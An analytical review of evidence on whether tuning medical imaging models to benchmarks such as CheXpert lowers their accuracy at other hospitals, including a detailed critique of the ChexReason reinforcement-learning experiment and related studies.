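It is also unclear which patients are affected. Salaudeen and colleagues write that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest, which includes the heart). The analysis they describe compared how common various characteristics were in the selected films and in the full set, and found differences in sex, race, support devices and the "Pleural Other" label. If a label is more common among the selected films, that suggests the models may do worse on patients with that label, but confirming it would require measuring the models' accuracy on all of those patients.

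For a hospital, the biggest limitation of OODSelect is that it needs labelled films and predictions from many models, so a radiologist can't use it to tell in advance whether a new film belongs to the group on which the better model does worse. The correlations also don't show how much accuracy differs between models. With a correlation of −0.98, the best model could be 10 points worse than the weakest one on those films, or half a point worse.

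The task is also simpler than the one most products perform. If a model mistakes a shadow for pneumonia on a film that shows a broken rib, its answer of "finding" is still scored as correct. Results could be better or worse for a model that has to name the finding.

### The "worst model" in the press

MIT publicised the study with a stronger claim. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), the senior researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the size of the largest subset of each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The 6% comes from a collection of sketches and other pictures of everyday objects. The medical figures are 25% and 40% for the two Camelyon17 hospitals and 75% for the chest X-rays.

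At correlations of −0.46 and −0.60, models with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on those films, but ID accuracy accounts for between a fifth and a little over a third of the variation in accuracy on them. That is too weak a relationship to show that the best model became the worst. The statement is much closer to the truth for the 40,000-film subset, where the rank correlation was −0.98 and the order of the models was almost exactly reversed. It is therefore fair for about 56% of the Boston films but overstated for 75%.

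Jarvis also describes the result as applying to patients at a second hospital after training at a first, but the units are films, and the training data came from four collections. More importantly, a hospital can't buy one model for the 40,000 films and another for the rest unless it knows which films are which. If it has to use one model for everyone, the relevant correlation is the one over all the films, which favours the model with the higher ID score. The subset still matters if its patients are sicker or belong to a group that already receives worse care.

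### CheXpert competitors at the NIH

Competitions offer another test, because entrants try hard to raise a benchmark score. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) ran eight models that different teams had submitted to the CheXpert competition, unchanged, on 420 frontal films from the NIH. The models had to detect the same five findings as in the competition. The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing, and is high only if a model does well on both positive and negative films.

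| Finding | Models at Stanford | Models at NIH | Radiologists at Stanford | Radiologists at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five findings | 0.570 | 0.578 | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.517 | 0.566 | 0.492 |
| Consolidation | 0.336 | 0.551 | 0.359 | 0.455 |

On average, the models did as well at the NIH as at Stanford. At the NIH, none was significantly worse than the radiologists, and five of the eight were significantly better. Competing on CheXpert evidently had not made these models unfit for use at another hospital.

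The models' score for an enlarged heart fell by 0.126 on the NIH films, while the radiologists' score fell by 0.074. The NIH films were therefore probably harder, or their labels less clear, and only part of the models' fall needs another explanation, such as a failure to generalise. The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists read the two sets. The score also changes with how common a finding is, and the NIH sample contained at least 50 films for each finding according to the original labels.

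In a second experiment, a physician used a phone to photograph the Stanford test films on a computer screen, so the images changed but the patients and labels stayed the same. All eight models scored significantly lower on the photographs, and their average score fell from 0.570 to 0.534. Three models were significantly worse than radiologists who had seen the original films, and the other five showed no significant difference.

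Rajpurkar and colleagues compare the models with radiologists, not with their leaderboard positions, so the study doesn't show whether the ranking held. Its 420 films would hardly have been enough to rank models as closely matched as those at the top of the CheXpert leaderboard. The study does show that a group of models developed for one hospital's benchmark can be useful at another.

### Prostate biopsies on two continents

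The PANDA challenge, a much larger contest, asked teams to build algorithms that grade prostate biopsies, which pathologists do by judging how abnormal the glands' pattern looks. According to *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), 1,010 teams submitted 34,262 versions of their algorithms in about three months. They trained them on 10,616 biopsies from one Dutch and one Swedish centre. Teams could check their progress on 393 further biopsies, while the organisers secretly scored every version on another 545 from the same two centres.

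Although teams had so many attempts, it doesn't seem that many of them tuned their algorithms to the peculiarities of the 393 biopsies. Many teams scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on those biopsies, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements in grade more than small ones, and they performed similarly on the hidden biopsies. But the hidden biopsies came from the same centres, so good results on them don't rule out that the algorithms had become too specialised in those centres' slides.

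Thirty-three teams applied for further testing. The organisers then chose 15 of them, all from the top 30, and ran their algorithms on biopsies from elsewhere.

| Test set | Biopsies | Average agreement (kappa) | Cancers detected | Benign biopsies cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two centres | 545 | 0.931 | 99.7% | 92.9% |
| United States | 741 | 0.862 | 98.6% | 75.2% |
| Karolinska University Hospital, Sweden | 330 | 0.868 | 97.7% | 84.3% |

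The last two columns are for one algorithm, chosen because its performance was in the middle of the group. It still found nearly all the cancers in the American biopsies, but its false alarms rose from about 7 to 25 per 100 benign biopsies. Bulten and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was the decision threshold, which the teams had set without seeing any outside biopsies. Adjusting the threshold using some biopsies from each new site might help.

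Differences in grading habits are a less likely cause. When European specialists graded American biopsies and American specialists graded European ones, the majority votes agreed closely with the original grades (kappas of 0.939 and 0.943). Selection probably explains some of the fall, because the organisers chose the 15 teams partly for their scores on the 545 biopsies, and some of those scores will have been high by chance.

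The main outside results are averages over the 15 teams, so they show a gap in performance but don't show that the ranking failed. PANDA could provide better evidence on the trade-off than most studies because the organisers received successive versions of the teams' algorithms. Running the early and late versions on the American biopsies could show whether three months of raising the score on European slides also improved performance in the United States.

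### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The clearest evidence on whether competition rankings hold at other hospitals comes from the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, where models outline brain tumours on MRI scans. In 2022 the organisers sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, 24 of which had supplied no training data. Five of the models were new entries, and the other 36 came from BraTS 2021, an earlier competition that used the same training scans but didn't tell entrants which hospital each scan came from.

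The new entrants had that information and a task that rewarded performance across hospitals. Even so, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from the older competition took the first six places, and the best three new entrants came seventh to ninth. The leaders on the old benchmark were still ahead on a test that had more than four times as many scans and in which most of the institutions were new to them.

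Two things limit what we can conclude from this. The new entrants made little use of the information about hospitals, and only one tried to deal with differences between hospitals. The BraTS training scans also came from 23 sites, so this benchmark, unlike CheXpert's, already rewarded models that worked at several hospitals.

The reference outlines may have favoured the older models as well. Staff at the participating hospitals started with outlines produced by a group of models trained on BraTS data, which experts then corrected. Where the experts left a doubtful boundary unchanged, a model similar to those in the group would have an advantage. One of the three methods in the group was nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program on which many of the BraTS entries were built, including the top-ranked model.

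For a buyer, the differences between hospitals may matter more than the ranking of the models. Zenk and colleagues found that the top models performed similarly at any one institution, while the same model's performance varied much more between institutions. Choosing the second-best model would therefore have made little difference at most hospitals. At a few institutions nearly all the models did worse, and choosing a different top model would not have solved the problem. The top-ranked model also failed badly on some scans, even at institutions that had supplied training data.

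Rankings can change even when models perform almost equally well, as a smaller competition shows. In *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results*, Payette, Steger and colleagues (2025) evaluated 17 algorithms that outline tissues in MRI scans of fetal brains. Two of the four hospitals in the test had supplied training scans and two had not. The teams' ranking changed between these two pairs of hospitals, but the five best average scores for overlap with the experts' outlines lay between 0.81 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only 160 test scans, algorithms this close can easily change order by chance, and a hospital would lose little by choosing the wrong one of the five.

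### Choosing a model for a hospital it has never seen

If the benchmark score alone isn't enough to choose a model, developers could, for example, look at what each model has learned. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models that can infer a patient's age, sex or race from the image and may use this as a shortcut. They measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups of patients, mainly on chest X-rays from six collections.

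Training methods that correct for such shortcuts made models fairer on data from the original source, but the fairest models there were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Models whose internal features carried less information about patients' demographics tended to be fairer elsewhere, so a developer could select models on this basis without any data from the new hospital. This rule selects only for fairness, and a model that performs equally poorly for every group would also satisfy it, so developers also have to consider overall performance.

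The more obvious rule is to test the candidates at a second hospital and keep the best. This should work well in cases like Camelyon17, where models with the same benchmark score range from 50% to 95% accuracy at an outside hospital, so even a modest sample can identify the bad ones. With 500 independent cases, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is small enough to reject a model that is guessing, but far too large to separate the leading CheXpert entries. The 500 cases should come from many patients, since 500 patches from one slide would contain far less information.

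Developers can also use data from another hospital to decide when to stop training. Teney and colleagues repeated their plots with a second outside hospital, which WILDS sets aside for choosing models, and again found that OOD accuracy could fall as ID accuracy rose. Developers who tracked only the benchmark score would have trained past the point where OOD accuracy peaked, but they could have seen the decline by also tracking accuracy at this hospital.

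Whether the chosen model is also the best at a third hospital depends on how similar that hospital is to the second. The benchmark order of the 944 Camelyon17 models held fairly well at one outside hospital and poorly at the other, so a developer who had checked only the hospital where it held would have been too confident about the other. A model that relies on a shortcut would also pass the test if the shortcut still worked at the hospital used for testing, as in the marker example.

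If a developer tests 50 similar models at a second hospital and keeps the highest scorer, luck will also inflate that model's score there. A fair estimate of its performance needs cases that weren't used to choose it, preferably from the hospital that intends to use it.

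## The ChexReason experiment: training towards CheXpert labels

The ChexReason experiment comes closer than most studies to a proper test of the trade-off. Berger and colleagues further trained one model with rewards based on CheXpert's labelling scheme, and scored it on the same CheXpert and NIH films before and after. Its score rose by 23% on CheXpert and fell by 19% on NIH. Berger and colleagues concluded that developing models for benchmarks "may inadvertently disfavor models with broader real-world viability".

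### Two stages of training

ChexReason began as MedGemma-4B, a Google model that takes images and text and answers in text. The first stage of training was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The 2,000 examples came from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection. Google's Gemini 2.5 wrote the reasoning for them. Berger and colleagues tried four answer formats and kept a short free-form analysis followed by a list of findings, because it had the highest macro-F1 on validation films.

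The second stage trained the model on 1,000 Boston cases with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes several answers for each film, without example answers to copy, and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the higher-reward answers more likely and the lower-reward ones less likely.

Berger and colleagues tried two rewards. The simpler one checks the format of the answer and compares its list of findings with the film's labels. The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of findings that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose a film's labels are edema (fluid in the lungs), lung opacity and support devices, and the model writes four answers:

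| Findings in the answer | In both lists | In at least one list | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, lung opacity, support devices | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | +1.36 |
| Edema, support devices | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | +0.49 |
| Edema, enlarged heart | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| No finding | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | −1.25 |

The relative reward is the reward minus the group's average (0.48), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.38). Training makes answers with a positive relative reward more likely. An answer that misses one finding scores above average in this group, but it would score below average in a group where all the others were perfect. The written reasoning doesn't affect the comparison, so GRPO changes the reasoning only through its connection with the final list.

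A model can also increase this kind of reward by learning which labels usually go together, even if it detects nothing new in the X-ray. Edema is one of the conditions that make a lung look opaque, so once a model has reported edema, adding "lung opacity" tells a doctor almost nothing more. But the model loses a third of the reward if it leaves that label out.

The more elaborate reward gave 100 points for an exact match and partial credit for recall and precision. It also applied penalties, for example when one finding made up more than 70% of the last 100 predictions. It worked no better than the simple reward, with a validation macro-F1 of 0.257 against 0.258.

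### The results and the authors' explanation

The table gives macro-F1 for the model's three stages and for two other models that Berger and colleagues tested. NV-Reason-CXR-3B is a chest X-ray model from NVIDIA, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a general-purpose model without medical training.

| Model | CheXpert (518 cases) | NIH (488 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, untuned | 0.362 | 0.243 |
| MedGemma after SFT | 0.282 | 0.299 |
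| ChexReason (SFT, then GRPO) | 0.346 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.297 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.228 | 0.062 |

Berger and colleagues attribute the opposite changes in the CheXpert and NIH results to labelling. CheXpert uses the same 14 categories as the Boston training data, while the NIH labels follow other rules. They think GRPO fitted the model to CheXpert's conventions rather than to general signs of disease. They think SFT did the reverse because Gemini's reasoning, which emphasises diagnostic principles, disrupted shortcuts the model had already learned.

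The ChexReason researchers see NV-Reason's large drop as the same failure they found in their own model, even though NV-Reason had far more training. They therefore attribute both to reinforcement learning on benchmark labels, at least for small models. They advise teams with limited resources to use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on carefully chosen examples instead. By contrast, the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) had reported that reinforcement learning generalised better than SFT when Google trained MedGemma.

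The explanation is based only on the scores. Berger and colleagues did not alter any films to see which cues the model used, whereas DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the markers on COVID-19 films.

### Fourteen findings against nine

The two columns of scores average different findings. The CheXpert score covers all 14 categories, but the NIH score covers only the nine that Berger and colleagues could match. Their paper doesn't give a CheXpert average for those nine. It can be calculated from their scores for each finding, and is in the middle row here:

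| Findings averaged | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, all 14 | 0.282 | 0.346 | +0.06 |
| CheXpert, the nine shared with the NIH | 0.264 | 0.274 | +0.01 |
| NIH, the same nine | 0.299 | 0.243 | −0.06 |

GRPO hardly changed the CheXpert score on the findings that both tests include. About 90% of the headline gain came from the other five findings, and about 65% came from lung opacity alone, where the score rose from 0.161 to 0.743. The NIH test couldn't measure that improvement because lung opacity isn't one of its nine categories. If it had been, and the model had gained as much on it there as on CheXpert, the NIH average would have risen by 0.008 instead of falling.

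Pleural effusion is also missing from the nine, although the NIH labels include effusion. *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023) matched the finding between the same two datasets, and it was one of those that transferred well in the study by Cohen and colleagues. On CheXpert, GRPO raised the score for pleural effusion from 0.464 to 0.625.

Comparing averages that cover different findings also exaggerates ChexReason's gap. Its NIH score is 30% below its CheXpert score when the CheXpert average covers 14 findings, but only 11% below when both averages cover the same nine.

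### GRPO largely reversed the fine-tuning

Lung opacity looks less like a new skill when the untuned model is included. These are the CheXpert scores for four findings at each stage:

| Finding | MedGemma, untuned | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.748 | 0.161 | 0.743 |
| Edema | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.132 |
| Consolidation | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.627 | 0.442 | 0.664 |

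SFT probably taught the model to leave "lung opacity" off its list, and GRPO to put it back, since a model is unlikely to lose the ability to see lung opacities after 2,000 examples and regain it after 1,000 more. Results for edema and consolidation, which both make the lung look opaque, moved in the opposite direction. The SFT model seems to have named the cause of the opacity more often, while ChexReason went back to naming the broad category.

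This supports part of Berger and colleagues' explanation, since the model seems to have learned CheXpert's conventions from the reward. It also shows why a higher CheXpert score isn't always an improvement. A doctor would usually rather know that a patient has edema than that the lung has an opacity.

The other findings follow a similar pattern. Across all 14 findings on CheXpert, ChexReason's scores differ by an average of 0.03 from those of the untuned model and 0.15 from those of the SFT model it was built on. On the Stanford data, GRPO therefore mostly reversed the changes that SFT had made to the model's scores. The untuned model had already been trained extensively on Boston films. The *MedGemma Technical Report* lists 231,483 examples from MIMIC-CXR, which Google used in several stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

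ChexReason and the untuned model both average 0.243 on the NIH films, which Berger and colleagues describe as a return to the baseline. But their scores on individual conditions differ. The untuned model scored 0.482 on enlarged hearts and 0.000 on pneumothorax (collapsed lung), while ChexReason scored 0.312 and 0.317.

The SFT model scored 0.416 on pneumothorax and the untuned model scored zero, a difference that accounts for more than four-fifths of the SFT model's lead on the NIH films. Without pneumothorax, the SFT model would score 0.284 and the untuned model 0.273. The untuned model can probably detect pneumothorax, however. In Google's own test on NIH films, reported in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it averaged 0.501 on lung opacity, pneumothorax and fracture. If it had scored zero on pneumothorax there too, it would have needed an average of 0.75 on the other two, which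 is hard to believe for fractures. The evidence that the SFT model learned something more general from Gemini's reasoning is therefore weak.

### A model that lists more findings

GRPO also made the model report about 75% more findings on the Boston validation films. Pooled over all findings, recall rose from 0.365 to 0.455, while precision fell from 0.480 to 0.343. Recall divided by precision gives the number of findings the model reported for each one in the labels, which rose from 0.76 to 1.33.

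The NIH score could have fallen for this reason alone. If ChexReason also lists more findings on the NIH films, it will raise more false alarms, which can lower F1 even if the model reads the films as well as before. Berger and colleagues give only F1 scores for the NIH films, so readers can't check this.

Another problem is that GRPO barely improved the model on validation films from the source of its training data, so these scores show little sign of a trade-off with performance elsewhere. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.253 to 0.258, and the F1 for all findings pooled together fell from 0.415 to 0.391. Even the small rise depends on choosing the best saved copy of the model, because macro-F1 had dropped to 0.242 by the end of GRPO training, below its level before GRPO began.

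### Stanford is an outside hospital too

Berger and colleagues call the CheXpert result in-distribution in their abstract, but they trained only on films from Boston. Google also lists both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 as data MedGemma had not seen during development, so both tests are external validation. After GRPO, the model scored higher at one unfamiliar hospital and lower at another.

Unlike the NIH set, CheXpert uses the same list of findings as the training data, so the result is better evidence about labelling schemes than about institutions. The labelling still matches only partly, because CheXpert's test labels come from radiologists rather than a program. The NIH films differ from the training data in hospital, patients, scanners, list of findings and labelling program, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

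Labelling and the choice of test films can greatly affect F1. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives two F1 scores for the untuned model on Boston films, each averaged over five findings. The model scores 0.889 on a test set with radiologist-checked labels, which excludes missing and uncertain labels, and 0.405 on another test set, which counts them as negative. This difference of 0.48 involves no change of hospital, yet it is larger than the difference between CheXpert and NIH scores for any model that Berger and colleagues tested.

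### NV-Reason-CXR-3B has a large gap but no proven loss

NV-Reason's score falls by far the most, from 0.755 on CheXpert to 0.297 on the NIH films. The choice of findings explains little of this drop, because the model still averages 0.688 on CheXpert over the nine shared findings.

This gap doesn't show that training did any harm, though. NV-Reason nearly matches the SFT model's NIH score, the best of the five models (0.297 against 0.299), and scores far higher on CheXpert. A hospital that chose among them by CheXpert score would have picked NV-Reason and given up only 0.002 on the NIH score.

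Showing that GRPO harmed NV-Reason would require its NIH score from before GRPO, which nobody has published. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues built NV-Reason from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as they describe in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025). They had a language model rewrite about 100,000 Boston reports in the style of a radiologist thinking aloud. After SFT on these, they ran GRPO on all 227,000 Boston studies, also with a reward based on Jaccard similarity. They added a penalty for short answers because, without it, the model learned to shorten its reasoning once its list of findings was right.

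NV-Reason's developers tested each stage only on CheXpert, which they call an out-of-distribution test because the training data came from Boston. They followed the protocol of *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), which keeps only frontal films and counts unlabelled findings as absent. GRPO raised macro-F1 from 0.497 to 0.600. Scores improved for 12 of the 14 findings, and the average over the nine that Berger and colleagues also scored at the NIH rose from 0.394 to 0.536. ChexReason's average over those nine rose by only 0.01. The two models therefore show different patterns, although part of NV-Reason's gain may come from the additional films it saw during GRPO.

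Myronenko and colleagues report a CheXpert score of 0.600 for NV-Reason, while Berger and colleagues report 0.755. Both scores cover 14 findings and 518 cases, and the discrepancy is unexplained. The largest differences are in uncommon findings such as fractures, where the scores are 0.200 and 0.750.

The model NVIDIA released may differ from the one in the paper, and it isn't clear what data it was trained on. NVIDIA's *NV-Reason-CXR-3B Overview* lists MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert together as data for training, testing and evaluation, without specifying which was used for what. According to the code repository, NVIDIA's *NV-Reason-CXR-3B*, the developers tested the model on the CheXpert test set during development. The repository also provides those films as a small practice set for GRPO. If the released model had been trained on them, its CheXpert score would be too high and much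 of the gap would be meaningless. There is no direct evidence that it was, but testing on the same films throughout development could also have favoured versions that happened to do well on them.

NV-Reason may also have trained on some NIH films. Radiologists dictated their reasoning for 100 NIH films, and NVIDIA says in a post for developers that the SFT data combines these recordings with the rewritten reports. A hundred films among 100,000 examples would probably make little difference.

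### Small tests and sensitive prompts

Berger and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their scores. Their test sets are only about twice the size of CheXpert's validation set of 234 films, which *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* (2021) found too small to compare models reliably.

Macro-F1 makes the problem worse because rare findings count as much as common ones. Suppose 10 of the NIH films show a certain finding, and a model flags 10 films for it, 4 of them correctly. Its F1 for that finding is 0.40. Replacing one false positive with a true case would raise that to 0.50, and raise macro-F1 over nine findings by 0.011. Five such changes, one in each of five rare findings, would shift macro-F1 by as much as it fell after GRPO.

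Chance is a less likely explanation because those changes would all have to go the same way, but it is still plausible. The NIH scores fell for seven of the nine findings and rose for lung lesions and pneumonia. If you toss nine fair coins, at least seven will land the same way up about 18% of the time. This comparison is crude because it ignores the size of each change and how often findings occur together. A better test would compare the two versions film by film.

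The wording of the prompt can affect scores more than the training does. Berger and colleagues tried nine prompts on the untuned MedGemma, and its macro-F1 on the validation films ranged from 0.108 to 0.270. Some prompts did badly because the program often couldn't read the answers. But even among the six prompts with at most 1% unreadable answers, scores ranged from 0.170 to 0.270, a larger difference than GRPO made on either test set.

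Different teams also get very different results for the untuned model. Over the same five CheXpert findings, Google reports an average F1 of 0.481, Myronenko and colleagues measured 0.494 with the public version, and Berger and colleagues' scores average 0.345. Differences in prompts are a plausible reason, since the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* warns that changing the prompt sometimes had a significant effect. Comparing ChexReason with the SFT model is safer than comparing either with the untuned model, because ChexReason and the SFT model had both learned the same answer format.

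### What a replication would need

One result deserves a follow-up. After a short round of GRPO on Boston labels, the model scored lower than before on most of the NIH findings, while its average score for those findings at Stanford barely changed. This might reflect a mild trade-off between labelling schemes, but it might also be noise, or the model might now report findings too often. The result is therefore only weak evidence that optimising for CheXpert makes a model worse at reading films from other hospitals.

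One of Berger and colleagues' four SFT versions learned to output only the labels, and testing it on the NIH films could help show whether the labels or GRPO caused ChexReason's poor score there. This version had the same kind of target as ChexReason but no reinforcement learning. If it also does poorly, the labels are the more likely cause. If it does as well as the version trained on Gemini's reasoning, GRPO would be the more likely cause. NVIDIA could likewise test NV-Reason's SFT version on the NIH films to find out whether GRPO raised or lowered NV-Reason's score there.

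A full replication should repeat both stages of training with several random seeds and save copies of the model throughout GRPO. Testing every copy on both hospitals' test sets would show whether the NIH score declines steadily as the CheXpert score rises. The researchers should score the same findings on both sets, including pleural effusion, and report precision and recall separately. They could get confidence intervals by resampling the test X-rays many times and comparing the two versions of the model on each sample.

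Better labels already exist for some of the NIH films. Google tested MedGemma on 1,962 of them, four times as many as this experiment used, with labels that radiologists had agreed on for lung opacity, pneumothorax and fracture. Testing on these films would show whether the large gain on lung opacity at Stanford also occurs at the NIH.

The researchers could also run the experiment in reverse, rewarding the model for matching NIH labels and then testing it at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan used a similar design for ordinary image networks, training on each of four datasets in turn. If each reward raised the score under its own labelling scheme and lowered it under the other, that would be good evidence that models learn labelling conventions from GRPO. Radiologists' labels would still be needed to determine whether GRPO also makes a model worse at reading films.

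## Other training experiments: objectives, fine-tuning and data

ChexReason scored lower on the NIH films after Berger and colleagues trained it with GRPO, but other teams that applied GRPO to medical images report gains on unfamiliar data. Besides the training objective, developers can change how they fine-tune a pretrained network and which hospitals supply its training films. Experiments on all three choices help show when raising the ID score lowers the OOD score.

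### Rewarding whole reports

Microsoft's UniRG-CXR writes complete reports on chest X-rays. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe building it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. They used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (GRPO) on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions, including the Boston and Stanford collections.

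The reward compares the model's report with the radiologist's. At first it is a weighted sum of three scores: text similarity (weight 0.370), agreement on 14 findings (0.253), and overlap in clinical terms and the relations between them (0.377). In a second step, a language model also counts the clinical errors, and the report gets an additional reward based on 1 / (errors + 1), which is 1 for a report with no errors and 0.5 for a report with one.

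To test how well the model transferred to new sites, the team trained a version without films from Indiana University, then ran it on those films and on 11,815 studies from other US facilities that had supplied no training data. The table gives the reciprocal of RadCliQ, a composite measure of report quality, so higher is better. MedVersa is another medical imaging model.

| Model | Indiana | Other US facilities |
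|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 1.11 |
| MedGemma | 1.48 | 0.92 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 0.71 |

UniRG-CXR scores highest in both places, but the table compares finished models, which differ in size, data and training, so it doesn't show what GRPO contributed. All four models score higher in Indiana, so the scores probably depend a lot on how each place writes its reports, and comparing the two columns is weak evidence about generalisation.

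Liu and colleagues compare the training stages only for models trained on Boston data and tested on Boston films. SFT alone scored 0.962, GRPO alone 0.950, and SFT followed by GRPO 1.110. The combined run also had two more passes through the data than either of the others, so some of its lead may come from longer training. The comparison is good evidence that GRPO can raise an ID score, but it doesn't test GRPO's effect on films from elsewhere.

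### Reward, data or test?

UniRG-CXR's results therefore don't contradict ChexReason's, but the two projects do differ in ways that could matter.

The two rewards partly overlap. The 14 findings in UniRG-CXR's reward are CheXpert's categories, so about a quarter of the first-stage reward encourages the same labelling scheme that ChexReason learned. Much of the rest depends on wording, which also varies between hospitals. The design of the reward did affect the ID score. On Boston films, the score was 11.4% lower than with the full recipe when the team used a single reward in one step, and 4.9% lower when it used the combined reward in one step. Both versions also lacked a penalty that the full recipe uses to keep the model from drifting too far in the second step. It is unknown whether a simpler reward would also have lowered scores at outside hospitals.

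The difference in data is much larger. ChexReason used 1,000 cases from one hospital for GRPO. A cue that works at one hospital earns little reward if most of the training images come from places where it fails, so varied data is a plausible reason for good transfer. Varied data doesn't guarantee it, though, because combining hospitals can create a new shortcut, as the experiments on pooled data below show.

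The tests also differ. ChexReason's NIH test used a different list of findings and different labelling rules from its training. UniRG-CXR's outside tests, like its training, used radiologists' reports as the reference, and their measures were closely related to its reward. A model can improve on such measures by writing more like a radiologist without detecting more in the X-ray.

The ratings that four radiologists gave to reports on Stanford films show some sign of this. They gave UniRG-CXR 3.92 out of 5, GPT-5 3.77 and MedGemma 3.41, and found an average of 2.49, 2.58 and 3.33 errors per report, respectively. UniRG-CXR still comes first, but only just ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 is clearly ahead of MedGemma, whereas the automatic scores put it well behind MedGemma at both outside sources. The films were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but I expect a general chatbot to lose points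 for style on the automatic measures.

A general-purpose model is less likely to have learned the house style of radiology reports. *UniRG*, Microsoft's own account of the project, describes the model as a research prototype that is not validated for clinical use.

### GRPO across types of image

*Med-R1* (2025) compares GRPO with SFT more cleanly, because both versions start from the same small model, Qwen2-VL-2B. Lai, Zhong and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about eight types of medical image, including CT, MRI, X-rays and microscope slides. They trained each model on one type and tested it on all eight. The reward was one point for the correct letter and one for the correct format.

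Averaged over all combinations of training and test image type, accuracy was 38.1% for the untrained model, 54.1% after SFT and 69.9% after GRPO. These averages include tests on the type of image each model trained on. After GRPO, accuracy was 96.7% on that type and 66.1% on the other seven, a large improvement on both. GRPO also beat SFT by at least 12 points on the other seven types, assuming SFT did at least as well on the type it trained on as on the others.

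GRPO on microscope images alone raised accuracy on X-rays from 39.3% to 74.9%. Microscope images can teach a model little about reading X-rays, so most of the gain probably comes from learning how this benchmark words its questions and answers. All the questions come from the same benchmark, so the experiment doesn't test a new hospital or labelling scheme. It does show that GRPO on a narrow set of images needn't reduce accuracy on others.

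The gains don't seem to come from written reasoning. Med-R1 did better when it gave only the answer (72.5%) than when it also wrote out its reasoning (69.9%). In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO made a chest X-ray model better than SFT did at writing reports and locating findings on the film, but that explicit reasoning brought no further improvement. These results give little support to Berger and colleagues' view that Gemini's written reasoning explains their SFT model's better NIH score.

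### Methods designed to ignore the hospital

If ordinary training picks up shortcuts, a different training objective might avoid them. Researchers have proposed many methods of this kind, known as domain generalisation. GroupDRO, for example, concentrates on the training hospital where the model performs worst. CORAL trains the network to represent films from different hospitals in statistically similar ways.

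Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared seven of these methods with ordinary training on pooled data. They kept the network design fixed, trained on X-rays from Boston and Stanford, and tested on PadChest, the Spanish collection. The table shows the AUROC on PadChest for some of these methods.

| Training | Eight findings | Pneumonia only |
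|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| CORAL | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| MLDG | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| Ordinary, on PadChest's own films | 0.894 | 0.841 |

No method was consistently better than ordinary training, and some were much worse. CORAL's lead on pneumonia is smaller than the standard deviation of ordinary training over five repeats (0.053). The last row shows there was room for improvement, especially on pneumonia.

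The researchers also tried choosing the settings and stopping point by the score on NIH films, which came from neither training hospital. For the eight findings, this lowered the PadChest score of six of the eight methods, including ordinary training, which fell from 0.862 to 0.845. The differences are small, but they show that choosing a model by its score at one outside hospital doesn't always improve its score at another. The NIH's different labelling rules may be part of the reason.

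The special methods did help when a shortcut was extreme, but only in intensive-care records, where the task was to predict death in hospital. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a corrupted copy of the correct answer, which was wrong in 10% of cases on average in training and 90% in the test. The model trained in the ordinary way relied on this copy and had an AUROC of 0.305, far worse than guessing. The best special method reached 0.400, still worse than guessing, while ordinary training without the copy reached 0.879.

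They also created a shortcut in the X-ray data by discarding films until pneumonia was much more common in men than in women at the training hospitals (20% against 2% in Boston), but equally common in both sexes in the test data. Ordinary training scored 0.640 and the best alternative 0.653, so the alternative methods gave little protection against the shortcut.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma had more success with a cruder shortcut in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2021). They shifted every training film without pneumonia downwards but did not shift the test films. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 80% on the two source collections and 55.1% on a third, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Training on the RSNA films gave 73.8%, so they were hard to classify, but a model could do much better than 55.1%.

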